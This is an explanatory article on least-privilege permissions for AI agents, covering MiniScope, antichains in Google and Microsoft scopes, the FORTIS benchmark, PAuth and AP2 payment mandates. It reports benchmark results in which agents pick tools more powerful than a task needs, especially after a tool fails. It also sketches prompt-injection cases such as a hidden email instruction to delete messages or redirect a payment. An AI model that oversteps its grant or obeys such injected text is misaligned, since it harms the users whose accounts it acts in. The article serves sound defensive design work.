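If every method accepted only one scope, finding the smallest set would be easy. In Google Calendar, however, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an integer programming problem, a kind of optimisation in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Each scope `v` gets a value `x(v)`, which is 1 if the agent requests the scope and 0 if it does not:

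```
Minimise      the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v

subject to    for every method in the plan:
              the sum of x(v) over the scopes that allow it ≥ 1
```

The second part means the agent must request at least one scope for each method it plans to use. Zhu and colleagues base a scope's cost on the number of methods it allows, though a developer could choose other costs.

Suppose an agent needs to read a calendar's details, find that calendar in Alice's list and check when she is busy. These steps use three methods. Google's *Calendars* page names five scopes that each authorise `calendars.get`, Google also lists five for `calendarList.get`, and Google's *Freebusy* page gives four for `freebusy.query`. The table shows the ones that matter here. The "yes" entries come from Google, but the costs are invented to keep the sums simple:

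| Scope | `calendars.get` | `calendarList.get` | `freebusy.query` | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| `calendar.calendars.readonly` | Yes | – | – | 1 |
| `calendar.calendarlist.readonly` | – | Yes | – | 3 |
| `calendar.freebusy` | – | – | Yes | 1 |
| `calendar.app.created` | Yes | Yes | – | 20 |
| `calendar.readonly` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| `calendar` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37 |

The agent could request the full `calendar` scope, which has a weight of 37, or `calendar.readonly`, which has a weight of 12. It could also combine `calendar.app.created` with `calendar.freebusy`, for a total of 21. The three narrow scopes at the top have the lowest total weight, 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Unlike `calendar.readonly`, they don't let the agent read the details of Alice's appointments, but she will see three permissions on her consent screen instead of one.

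In this case, a program could have found the answer by picking the narrowest scope for each method and combining them, but that doesn't always work. Suppose the agent also needed a method that accepts only `calendar.readonly` or `calendar`. It would have to request `calendar.readonly`, which already covers the other three methods, so the narrower scopes would be unnecessary. If scopes overlap without being nested, unnecessary ones can also grant access to methods the task doesn't use.

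Adding up the number of methods in each scope also has a drawback, because it counts shared methods twice. Suppose two scopes each allow 10 methods and have eight in common. Together they allow 12 methods, but their total is 20. A single scope with 15 methods would have a lower total and so be selected, even though it allows more.

### From the calculation to a working system

MiniScope also enforces the result. It stores the user's credentials, so the agent never holds them, and starts the agent with no permissions. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out which scopes are missing. It then prompts the user to allow them once, for the current session, or always. MiniScope checks each call before passing it to the service.

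This helps when a hidden instruction requires a permission the agent doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent to delete the message after replying. An agent with read-only access would have to ask for permission to delete messages, which the user could refuse. But if the agent already has permission to send email, MiniScope will not stop it from writing to the wrong person.

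The solver also takes the agent's plan as given. If the agent plans to read the whole mailbox to find one flight confirmation, MiniScope will calculate the smallest set of scopes for reading the whole mailbox. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several places to apply least privilege, including the tools an agent can see, whether a step needs a tool at all, the values in a call and the data that comes back. MiniScope mainly addresses which methods the agent may call.

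### Could a language model choose the scopes?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the solver. They generated requests for ten real applications, gave five models the plan for each request and the table of methods and scopes, and asked them for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. A choice counted as a mismatch if it was insufficient or broader than MiniScope's.

Overall, the three commercial models matched MiniScope 70–83% of the time, compared with 20–34% for the two open models. The models did best with services such as Dropbox, where each method belongs to one scope. They did worse with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, where mismatch rates could exceed 40% even when the task needed only one method. When a task involved several applications, the lowest mismatch rate was about a third, and some models never matched MiniScope.

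Many of the excesses were small. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed between 3% and 12% more methods than MiniScope's, depending on the type of task. For Qwen3-30B, one of the open models, the range was 28% to 119%.

The comparison also uses MiniScope's definition of "smallest". Under that definition, a model that chose `calendar.events.owned` to protect other people's calendars would have counted as over-privileged, because that scope allows more methods than `calendar.events`. Some of the Google Calendar mismatches may therefore have been sensible choices.

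The models in this test are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But an ordinary program can solve the formula exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step. MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. Asking a model instead used about 50,000 extra tokens (pieces of text) for a task with several applications, which cost about $0.06.

### How often would people have to approve something?

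A smaller grant usually means more requests for permission later. To estimate how many, Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate three months of Gmail requests, then simulated four users with different habits. One always clicked "Always allow", one always clicked "Allow once", and one gave permanent permission only for reading. The fourth was a language model instructed to be careful about security.

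The reported confirmation rates ranged from 18% to 60%. This range evidently excludes the user who always allowed everything and had to answer only the first few prompts. When a model played the user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as a system that required confirmation for each method separately.

The simulation involved no real people, so it could not show whether anyone would read the prompts. At these rates, someone who made 500 requests would see between 90 and 300 prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 prompts.

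### When there is no smallest grant

MiniScope always returns an answer because it gives each scope a number and minimises the total. Xu instead compares what grants actually allow, without assuming that a number can capture it. The comparison uses three definitions, where `F` and `G` are grants:

```
footprint(F)              = every method that at least one scope in F allows

F is sufficient           if footprint(F) contains every method the task needs

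F is smaller than G       if footprint(G) contains everything in footprint(F),
                          and more
```

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. Suppose an agent needs to list Alice's events, and a service offers two scopes that allow this. One also lets the agent read her contacts, and the other lets it change her settings. Both are minimal, because neither scope's footprint contains the other's. A set of grants in which none is smaller than another is called an antichain.

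Xu looked for antichains in the authorization tables that Microsoft and Google publish. There is no public record of the tasks agents carry out, so Xu derived tasks from the structure of the tables. A Google "resource task", for example, consists of all the methods for one type of object, such as those for reading, changing and deleting it. For Microsoft Graph, Xu grouped endpoints with similar addresses.

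| Tasks | Number | No single smallest grant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft Graph, work account with a signed-in user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, app acting without a user | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The rate for personal Microsoft accounts is based on only 24 tasks. The large gap between Google and Microsoft is more reliable, and Xu attributes it to Google's finer scopes within each service. Random groups of two, three or five methods from the same Google API gave similar rates, between 3.4% and 4.0%.

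These figures apply to tasks built this way, and users may encounter the problem more or less often. They will rarely encounter it if they mostly ask agents to do things that have a unique smallest grant. They could encounter it more often than the table suggests because Xu compared scopes by the methods they allow, without accounting for limits on objects. By that measure, `calendar.events` is smaller than `calendar.events.owned`, but neither would be smaller if the comparison included which calendars each one reaches.

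### Wide access or powerful access

One of Xu's examples comes from BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large sets of data. An agent that needs to read information about a BigQuery project can use either of two minimal grants:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---:|---:|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

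(The second scope is meant to be read-only. Xu counted changes mainly by the type of web request each method uses, so some of the 61 may not really change anything.)

The first grant reaches less but allows more changes. A company that fears a hijacked agent might delete data could prefer the second, while one with secrets in its other Google services could prefer the first. If MiniScope minimized the number of methods, it would choose `bigquery`, even though the agent only needs to read.

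Many antichains are easier to deal with. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an agent can use a minimal grant that reaches 6 endpoints or one that reaches 265. Neither contains the other, but the first is the obvious choice unless one of its 6 endpoints is unusually dangerous.

To see how often choosing between two grants means trading one risk for another, Xu compared the grants in each pair on four measures: how many methods or endpoints they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. At least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders in 28.7% of the Google pairs. The rates were 23.4% for Microsoft work accounts and 15.7% for apps acting without a user. In most pairs, then, the measures did not conflict, and a program could recommend one grant without deciding which risk was worse.

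A provider could also remove an antichain by adding a narrower permission, though each addition would make the catalogue longer. Both BigQuery grants allow the methods the task needs, so a new scope with only those methods would be narrower than either. Xu found that between 41.3% and 66.9% of the pairs in the main groups arose largely because permissions divided a service unevenly, a problem that an intermediate permission could fix.

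### Does an agent need the whole plan first?

MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions for a complete plan, while MCP lets an agent ask for permissions one step at a time. In principle, choosing the narrowest scope at each step can lead to a larger total grant than choosing scopes for the whole plan at once. Xu tested this on 23,448 invented workflows, each with two to eight methods from one Google API.

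Choosing scopes one method at a time, and taking the narrowest option each time, produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Even when Xu deliberately picked the widest minimal grant for each method, the result was larger than necessary in only 5.5% of workflows.

This weakens one argument for planning all of an agent's permissions in advance. At least at Google, planning ahead would mostly save the user from interruptions without making the final grant much smaller. Xu could not run the same test on Microsoft Graph, where antichains are more common. Each workflow in the test also used only one API.

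### What models choose when several grants are minimal

Xu then asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient grants. Each list mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and the instruction was to take the one that gave the least additional authority. The models saw the permission names and made 1,708 decisions in all:

| Result | Share of decisions |
|---|---:|
| Chose a minimal grant | 99.0% |
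| Chose the grant with the fewest endpoints | 74.1% |
| Chose a grant that was smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| Chose a grant that was no better than another option on any measure and worse on at least one | 22.1% |

A benchmark that checked only for minimal grants would give these models an almost perfect score. The 66.7% figure is harder to interpret because some lists had no grant that was smallest on every measure. The 22.1% in the last row is better evidence of avoidable mistakes, since in those decisions the models could have chosen a safer grant whichever of the four risks mattered most.

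The models chose better when they could see how far each grant reached. In a separate test that offered only minimal grants, they chose the one with the smallest reach 54.6% of the time when they saw only names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many methods or endpoints each grant allowed. The names alone evidently gave too little information about reach, which is unsurprising given names like Google Calendar's.

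The models had an easier job than a real agent, because Xu had already listed the sufficient grants for them. An agent that writes its own request could also ask for too little or for a scope that does not exist.

### Why one risk scale is not enough

Many systems avoid these comparisons by placing permissions on a single scale. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a level from 1 to 4. Xu assigned each grant with several permissions the highest level among them. As a result, 67.4% of the incomparable pairs for work accounts had the same level, as did 74.4% of those for apps acting without a user.

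A tie is not necessarily wrong for these pairs, since neither grant is smaller. But the scale also tied about 61% of pairs in which one grant was smaller. Its main problem is therefore that four levels are too few to show many differences, whether or not a unique smallest grant exists.

For example, an app that needs to list and create OAuth permission grants can use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Microsoft puts both at level 4, perhaps with good reason, since an app that can create permission grants could give other apps access. But an administrator who sees only the level cannot tell that the first permission reaches over thirty times as many endpoints as the second.

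Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, used a similar scale to test whether agents take more power than they need. Their benchmark has five levels:

| Level | What it allows |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Observing, such as counting unread messages |
| 1 | Reading content |
| 2 | Making changes that can be undone |
| 3 | Taking a single action that cannot be undone |
| 4 | Bulk or administrative actions |

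An agent first chooses a skill, which is a written description of how to do a type of task and what actions the skill permits. To count unread emails, it could choose `email-observe` (level 0) or `email-manage` (level 4), which also covers bulk changes and mass mailings. The benchmark marks the lowest sufficient level as correct. Ten models failed this part between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time, nearly always by choosing a skill with more power than the task needed.

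These failure rates look very different from Xu's 99.0%, but the models had different instructions. Li and colleagues deliberately did not ask them to prefer the least power and did not show them the levels. Xu told the models to minimise authority and gave them a list of grants that would all work. Models may be able to recognise a smaller grant when asked but not look for one on their own.

Li and colleagues designed FORTIS so that each task has exactly one correct answer. When two of them checked 200 answers, they agreed on 193. Most of the other seven involved a choice between one broad tool and several narrow ones, and they settled these through discussion. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but a real catalogue like Microsoft's isn't guaranteed to have only one correct answer for each task.

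Xu reconstructed the FORTIS scale from the types and names of API methods and applied it to Google. Depending on the version, the reconstructed scale gave the same level to 90.7% to 98.7% of incomparable pairs of grants. It also did so for most pairs in which one grant was smaller. These results are weak evidence about FORTIS's own labels, but they show that a scale that works for 20 carefully written skills may not distinguish between the permissions of a real service.

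### What a simple scale can still do

Even a rough scale can help an agent when its options are clearly different. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) presents 544 tasks, each with six tools that can all do the job. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal HR system or by writing directly to the company database. In these tests, agents often chose a more powerful tool than necessary, especially after another tool failed.

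*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested adding a short label to each of these tools, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format about response times did not help. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried each ordinary one once. Combining the privilege labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better.

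An independent rater checked 150 of the tools and chose the same class as the researchers (read, write or administer) for 82% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a tool the researchers had labelled "write" should be "administer". The labels may be accurate enough to steer an agent away from a company database, but they are a weak basis for deciding between two similar permissions.

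Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a scale that scores reading as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. They say the scale does not measure how sensitive the data is. On the scale alone, permission to read Alice's entire mailbox would score lower than permission to change her calendar.

They therefore add a second test, for combinations. An agent should not have all three of the following in the same session: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out or change things. The system multiplies the cost by 1.5 when an agent has one of these and by 3 when it has two, and it refuses the third. This would catch the danger of combining `gmail.send` with access to a calendar that contains private appointments and outsiders' invitations, which scoring each scope separately would miss.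 But applied strictly, it could also stop Alice's agent from moving her meeting after reading an invitation.

A vocabulary with one risk score per permission would have the same gaps. Alice could see from the scores that deleting a calendar is more serious than viewing one, but a company couldn't use them to choose between the BigQuery grant that reaches more and the one that can change more. To support that choice, the vocabulary would have to describe reach, the power to make changes and access to sensitive data separately, and account for what the agent already holds.

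Xu suggests showing the alternative grants to whoever approves the request. A company's administrator could compare the two BigQuery scopes and choose based on what the company most wants to protect. A list of method counts would help Alice much less, because she would have to work out what each number meant for her own mail and calendar.

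## Could people approve a task instead of a list of permissions?

Alice wants her meeting moved to Friday and its attendees told. Several projects try to let people approve something closer to that request than a list of methods or scopes. Some keep the existing scopes and use a language model to check them against the task. PAuth, developed by Sharma and colleagues, replaces scopes with rules that each service derives from the task. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a person sign either a specific order or a set of limits.

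### Checking scopes against the task

The smallest change is to the authorization server. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025) proposes a server that compares the scopes an agent requests with the agent's task and issues a token for only the scopes the task needs. If an agent asked for `events:write` to summarise Alice's week, the server could leave that scope out. OAuth already allows a server to grant less than a client requests.

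No suitable test data existed, so El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, ASTRA, from the configurations of real MCP servers. It pairs tasks with appropriate and inappropriate scope requests. In their experiments, models could match scopes to tasks to some extent but had limitations, particularly when a task needed many scopes. MiniScope's developers found something similar when they asked models to choose scopes for tasks that involved several applications. Both tests are about a year old, and newer models may do better.

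The server also needs a trustworthy description of the task. If the agent supplies it, a hijacked agent can describe whatever task would justify the scopes it requests. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids this problem in its experiments because researchers wrote and reviewed the permitted actions and objects for each task, and the model could not change them. A company could do the same for a job its agents repeat every day, but nobody will have written such a list for Alice's request.

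IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, would make the approved task a separate object in OAuth. Tokens would belong to a task, and revoking the task would stop the agent from getting new tokens. The draft describes this as sufficient for low-risk work and leaves checks on individual actions to a second layer with its own specification.

Even a server that matched scopes perfectly could only choose from the provider's list. Alice's agent would still get `events:write`, because no narrower scope lets it move her meeting.

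### The argument against scopes

Sharma and colleagues argue that neither better matching nor finer scopes can solve the problem. Scopes leave out details such as the amount and payee, which have too many combinations to list. Some details also depend on another service. If someone asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, the amount of the Chase payment is unknown until Citi reports the balance, so no list of scopes written in advance can express the task.

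The argument works against scopes but is less decisive against structured requests, because a bank could define a RAR type with a field for "a quarter of the balance at Citi". The bank would then need to check the balance, since the agent could report a false one, and PAuth's main contribution is a way to do that.

A spending limit would not replace approval of a specific task, because it allows any payment up to the maximum. Sharma and colleagues classify spending limits as access control, which sets general boundaries for every task. They expect services to use these limits alongside PAuth.

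### Paying a quarter of a balance

In the main example, a user tells an agent to check whether the balance on a Citi credit card is over $1,000 and, if so, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs this text so the agent cannot change it, and the agent sends it to both banks.

Each bank's own language model translates the task into a short program, using a restricted form of the Python programming language. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the call this bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. Chase's slice looks roughly like this:

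```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

Chase now knows how to calculate the payment, but it still needs the balance. The agent asks Citi for it, and Citi returns a signed envelope that records the balance, $1,200, and how Citi produced that value. The agent attaches the envelope to its transfer request. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is more than $1,000, and divides it by four. It accepts the transfer if the amount is $300 and the money goes to Citi.

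If a hidden instruction makes the agent request $301 or send the money to someone called John, the request does not match the slice. Chase then asks the user about that exact transfer. The agent cannot forge a different balance because it does not have Citi's signing key.

The user approves one description, and the agent gets no general permission to make transfers. The banks still have to prevent some problems themselves. For example, an agent might repeat an authorised call from another session if a bank does not keep sessions separate. The balance could also change after Citi reports it and before Chase pays.

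Approving a task also reduces the user's privacy, because each service has to read the task to check it. Chase therefore learns that $300 is a quarter of the user's Citi balance. If the user had included a medical appointment in the same request, the banks would have seen that too.

### What the test showed

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, workplace messages, office work, travel and shopping. They also constructed 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool, or skipping a condition:

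| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Off-task calls blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include missing details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The perfect score for legitimate tasks therefore depended on complete instructions. In one original task, the agent had to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack. The rewritten version gave the colleague's name, her email address and the two channels. Someone has to supply these details, and people often use an agent to avoid looking them up.

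"Blocked" also means the service asked the user to approve the call, since PAuth does not refuse calls by itself. A user who approves prompts without reading them could still let an attacker's transfer through. But users should see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 required at least three calls and 26 at least five.

The translation step worked well. GPT-4.1 translated the tasks in the main runs, and three other models made no errors on the parts they were tested on. All four are old by the standards of late 2026. A translation cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model and type of task, and each service involved has to pay for its own translation.

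PAuth also assumes that the screen shows the user the real task, that each service reports its own data truthfully, and that the user reviews every task carefully. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause unnecessary prompts instead of unauthorised payments, because a faulty rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance.

That is convincing for random errors but less so for plausible misreadings. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice finds a recent incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and permits a refund to whoever sent it, without checking that the sender is a friend. If a shop had also paid the user 10.00 that week, the bank might authorise a payment to the shop without asking the user. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful.

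### Alice's meeting and her inbox

Suppose Alice asks her agent to move "Planning with Bob" to Friday 11 December and email the attendees. With invented tool names, the services might translate her request like this:

```
let meeting = first(Calendar.listEvents(), title = "Planning with Bob")
Calendar.update(meeting.id, date = "2026-12-11")
Gmail.send(meeting.attendees, LLM("tell them the new date"))
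```

This is much closer to what Alice wants than any combination of scopes. The calendar would accept one change to one meeting. Because it checks every value in the call, it could stop the agent from adding a stranger to the guest list, even if the same API method changes both the date and the guests. Gmail could compare the recipients with a guest list signed by the calendar. With RAR, Alice would need a second consent screen after the agent found the meeting.

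The text of the email is harder to authorise. PAuth cannot predict what a language model will write, so it treats the message as a value that nothing can match. Gmail would then show Alice the finished email and its recipients and prompt her to approve the message, which is probably worth one interruption. She could avoid the prompt by putting the exact wording in her request.

An envelope also proves only where a value came from. If an outsider organised the meeting, they may have chosen the guests, and the calendar would still sign the list. An attacker could also send Alice a second invitation called "Planning with Bob" and hope the rule selects it.

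PAuth is a poor fit for a request such as "handle my inbox while I'm away". The agent has to judge which messages to archive, whom to answer and what to write, so almost every action would lead to a prompt. The restricted programming language also has no loops, so it is unsuitable for an unknown number of messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as the main unsolved problem in the area. The difficulty is connecting a plain-language task and a series of agent decisions to something a service can enforce, which a new token format does not help with.

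Sharma and colleagues suggest that agents plan further ahead. Alice's agent could first ask to read her inbox, then submit a list of exact actions, such as archiving 12 messages and sending Mei a particular reply. Alice would be approving a plan, and the Claude Code data suggest that people pay some attention to plans. But she would have to approve another plan whenever new mail arrived. To leave the agent alone for a week, she would need limits that also apply to future messages. For example, the agent might be allowed to archive mail but not delete it, and to draft replies but not send them.

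### Signing a purchase or its limits

Payment companies are developing limits of this kind for purchases. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, a person authorises an agent by signing mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the card provider and payment network what it may spend.

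If the person is present, they see the final order and sign it. If they are away, they sign "open" mandates containing limits. The agent later adds its own signature to "closed" mandates for a specific purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check these against the limits. Suppose someone wants a particular pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The limits might include the following, with the first object in the checkout mandate and the second in the payment mandate:

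```json
{ "type": "checkout.line_items",
  "items": [
    { "id": "shoes",
      "acceptable_items": [ { "id": "BAB1234", "title": "Red Style" } ],
      "quantity": 1 }
  ] }

{ "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 9999 }
```

The maximum is in cents, so the agent can spend up to $99.99. Before signing, the person sees the agent's understanding of the purchase and confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint.

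AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a possible attacker. It therefore requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the approval screen and check the limits. A hijacked agent could still pay more than it needed to, but not more than the mandate allows. PAuth is meant to permit only the exact operation the user asked for, whereas AP2 gives the agent some freedom within the limits so that it can act when nobody is there.

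The limits are less reliable against repeated purchases. AP2 prohibits the agent from signing a second purchase under the same mandate until it has proof that the first was rejected. But the agent is the part most likely to be compromised, and payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

Some wishes also do not fit AP2's fields. In another example from the documentation, a person wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 has a standard limit for the price but not for closeness to the stage. The agent could list acceptable tickets, but the person would have to check the list. If a merchant is unsure what the person wants, it can bring them back to confirm.

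AP2 has ten standard kinds of limit, including payees, total budget and repeat payments. Anyone who adds another must define its name, its fields and the procedure for checking it. Two merchants that follow the same procedure should reach the same answer. This is an important improvement over RAR, which has no common rules for comparing one request with another.

But even a small vocabulary needs careful definitions. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets it to `100.50`. A developer could copy that example to mean $100.50, while a service that followed the definition might read it as about one dollar or reject it.

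AP2 is still developing. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed the protocol to its standards work. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework it had developed with Google. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is turning both into specifications. Online shops can already declare support for AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for agents that shop. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that the shop and the agent use mandates only if both support them.

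EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let merchants, card issuers and networks find out what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, which they do not routinely share today.

A mandate also cannot control what a purchase lets the agent do afterwards. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a cloud computer with read-only access. The price, payee and receipt are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credentials. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining such a purchase until software has determined what access it gives. In tests with simulated purchases, their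 design accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

### Where the vocabulary goes

PAuth does not require providers to agree on a list of permissions, but it moves much of the permission vocabulary into tool descriptions, because its slices are made of tool names and inputs. For example, Chase's model needs information about what `Citi.getBalance` returns. It could be the amount on the last statement or everything the customer owes today, and a quarter of the balance may be a different amount depending on which is meant. Citi's developers decide this, and other services have to learn it from the tool's description.

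This has some advantages over scopes. If two calendars use different names for the same action, such as `reschedule` and `update`, a capable model can match them. Providers also don't need to create a new permission for every distinction, because the slice limits the values in each call.

A vague or misleading tool description becomes a security problem. Sharma and colleagues keep web pages and emails away from the models that translate tasks into rules, so instructions hidden in those pages and emails cannot affect the rules. But the models read tool descriptions from every connected service, and a company could write one that leads another service to misinterpret the task.

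With PAuth, the user also never sees the rules that the services enforce. Alice sees only her own sentence, not the programs derived from it that her calendar and mail services enforce, whereas scopes at least show her a line of text about each permission. If a program leaves out one of her conditions, as the refund example did, she has no chance to notice.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit. Before approving her request, Alice might see a short list: move "Planning with Bob" to Friday 11 December, and send one email to its four attendees. This would be far easier for her to check than a program. But to produce such a list for any calendar, the software would need standard meanings for "move", "event" and "attendee", so providers would again have to agree on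 a vocabulary.

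## Where have shared permission vocabularies worked across organisations?

In several fields, different providers share a permission vocabulary. Websites sign people in with the same few scopes, US hospitals use one grammar for access to health records, and Australian banks must describe data sharing in the same words. The servers behind the social network Bluesky accept the same permissions, whoever runs them.

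### Signing in with OpenID Connect

OpenID Connect is the system behind many "Log in with Google" buttons. Sakimura, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, describe it as a layer on top of OAuth that lets a client verify who a user is and obtain basic information about them. The client requests the scope `openid` and can add four others. Connect2id, which makes software for the standard, lists the individual facts, or claims, that each one covers:

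| Scope | Claims | What they include |
|---|---:|---|
| `profile` | 14 | Name, picture, gender, birthdate, time zone |
| `email` | 2 | The email address and whether the provider has verified it |
| `phone` | 2 | The phone number and whether the provider has verified it |
| `address` | 1 | The postal address |

The OpenID Foundation maintains the OpenID Connect standard. Sign-in providers adopted it without any general law requiring them to. Developers can reuse most of the code they wrote for one provider when they add another, so a new provider has a good reason to use the same terms.

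These scopes only cover information about the user, so Alice's agent could not use them to move a meeting. They can also be coarse. A website that requests `profile` to get a name also requests the user's birthdate and gender. The standard lets websites request individual claims, but providers do not have to support this.

Providers also differ in what they return. Thales' *OpenID Connect scopes and claims* lists only 8 of the 14 claims under `profile`, leaving out the picture and time zone, among others. The user or provider may release even less. The `profile` scope therefore limits which claims a client can receive through it, but doesn't guarantee all of them.

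### How a health-record scope works

Health records need a larger vocabulary. HL7, which writes standards for health data, maintains a data model called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into types of resource, such as `Immunization` for vaccinations and `Observation` for measurements and test results. SMART on FHIR, which HL7 also maintains, builds OAuth scopes from these names.

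Suppose Alice wants an agent to read her laboratory results. HL7's *SMART App Launch* gives a scope for this:

```
patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory
```

| Part | Meaning here | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| `patient` | Data about one patient | `user` for everything the person signing in can access; `system` for software that runs without a user |
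| `Observation` | Measurements and test results | Any other FHIR resource type, or `*` for all of them |
| `rs` | Read and search | `c` for create, `u` for update, `d` for delete |
| `?category=…` | Only laboratory results | Other search filters |

The hospital's system determines that the request concerns Alice and returns her identifier alongside the access token. Because the scope doesn't name her, the same string works for any patient at any hospital that supports it.

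The first version had only `read`, `write` and `*` (both), and HL7's *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* let each record system decide which operations they allowed. So `write` could include deleting data at one hospital but not at another, even though both used the same data model.

Version 2 replaced these words with the five letters, partly in response to HL7's work with developers on finer scopes. The old `.read` became `.rs`, and `.write` became `.cud`. The letters must appear in the order `cruds`. Without this rule, a server might pick the valid letters `r` and `d` out of an old `.read` scope and grant permission to read and delete records.

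Version 2 also added the search filters. HL7 considers the more complicated ones experimental because servers may not support them consistently. One example selects only observations whose codes appear on a separate list of diabetes codes. Such filters are also hard to explain on a consent screen. HL7's *SMART App Launch* recommends reconsidering any filter that takes more than one sentence to explain, and avoiding jargon such as "Encounters", FHIR's word for visits and other contacts with a health service.

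### How US rules spread it

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but several government programmes require health-care providers to use certified products. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use these products.

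ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* requires certified software to let patients approve access to individual resource types. The consent screen may group these types under more user-friendly headings, but patients must still be able to choose individual types if they ask. Developers must also support category filters for observations and health conditions, so a patient can share laboratory results without their social history.

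The rules also moved the industry to a newer version of SMART. eCFR's *Application Programming Interface Standards* shows that the government's adoption of version 1 expired on 1 January 2026, leaving version 2.0.0 as the adopted version. After a lapse in government funding, ONC effectively gave developers until 1 March to update their products.

The required vocabulary is fairly small. A draft of version 10 of HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires 30 scopes for whole resource types and eight for particular categories, though US regulations still use version 6.1.0. By comparison, Slack has 84 scopes for one messaging service, but each of HL7's 38 can come in `patient`, `user` and `system` forms.

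Developers who work with several record systems appear to find the shared standard, FHIR, useful. *A national survey of digital health company experiences with electronic health record* covered 141 companies. Of those that worked with more than one record-system vendor, 73% used FHIR extensively, compared with 27% of those that worked with only one.

### What SMART on FHIR leaves unsolved

A hospital's own access rules still apply after it accepts a scope. If a doctor can't see certain records, an agent acting for that doctor can't either. Health Intersections' *#FHIR DevDays* (2019) explains that vendors had little interest in standardizing these rules, which affect how they design their systems. Two hospitals can therefore accept the same scope and return different data. One might refuse a request, while the other leaves out some results and reports success.

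The data also needs work after it arrives. *Registry Forge*, an October 2026 paper about software for collecting patient records, reports that the software received a mix of file types, including notes whose format varied by vendor. A shared scope let the software request the records but did not standardise their formats.

Even a standard list can contain errors. In HL7's draft, the web address in the social-history scope is formatted differently from the one for laboratory results, apparently because of a typo. A server that uses the correct address might refuse a client that copies the mistaken one.

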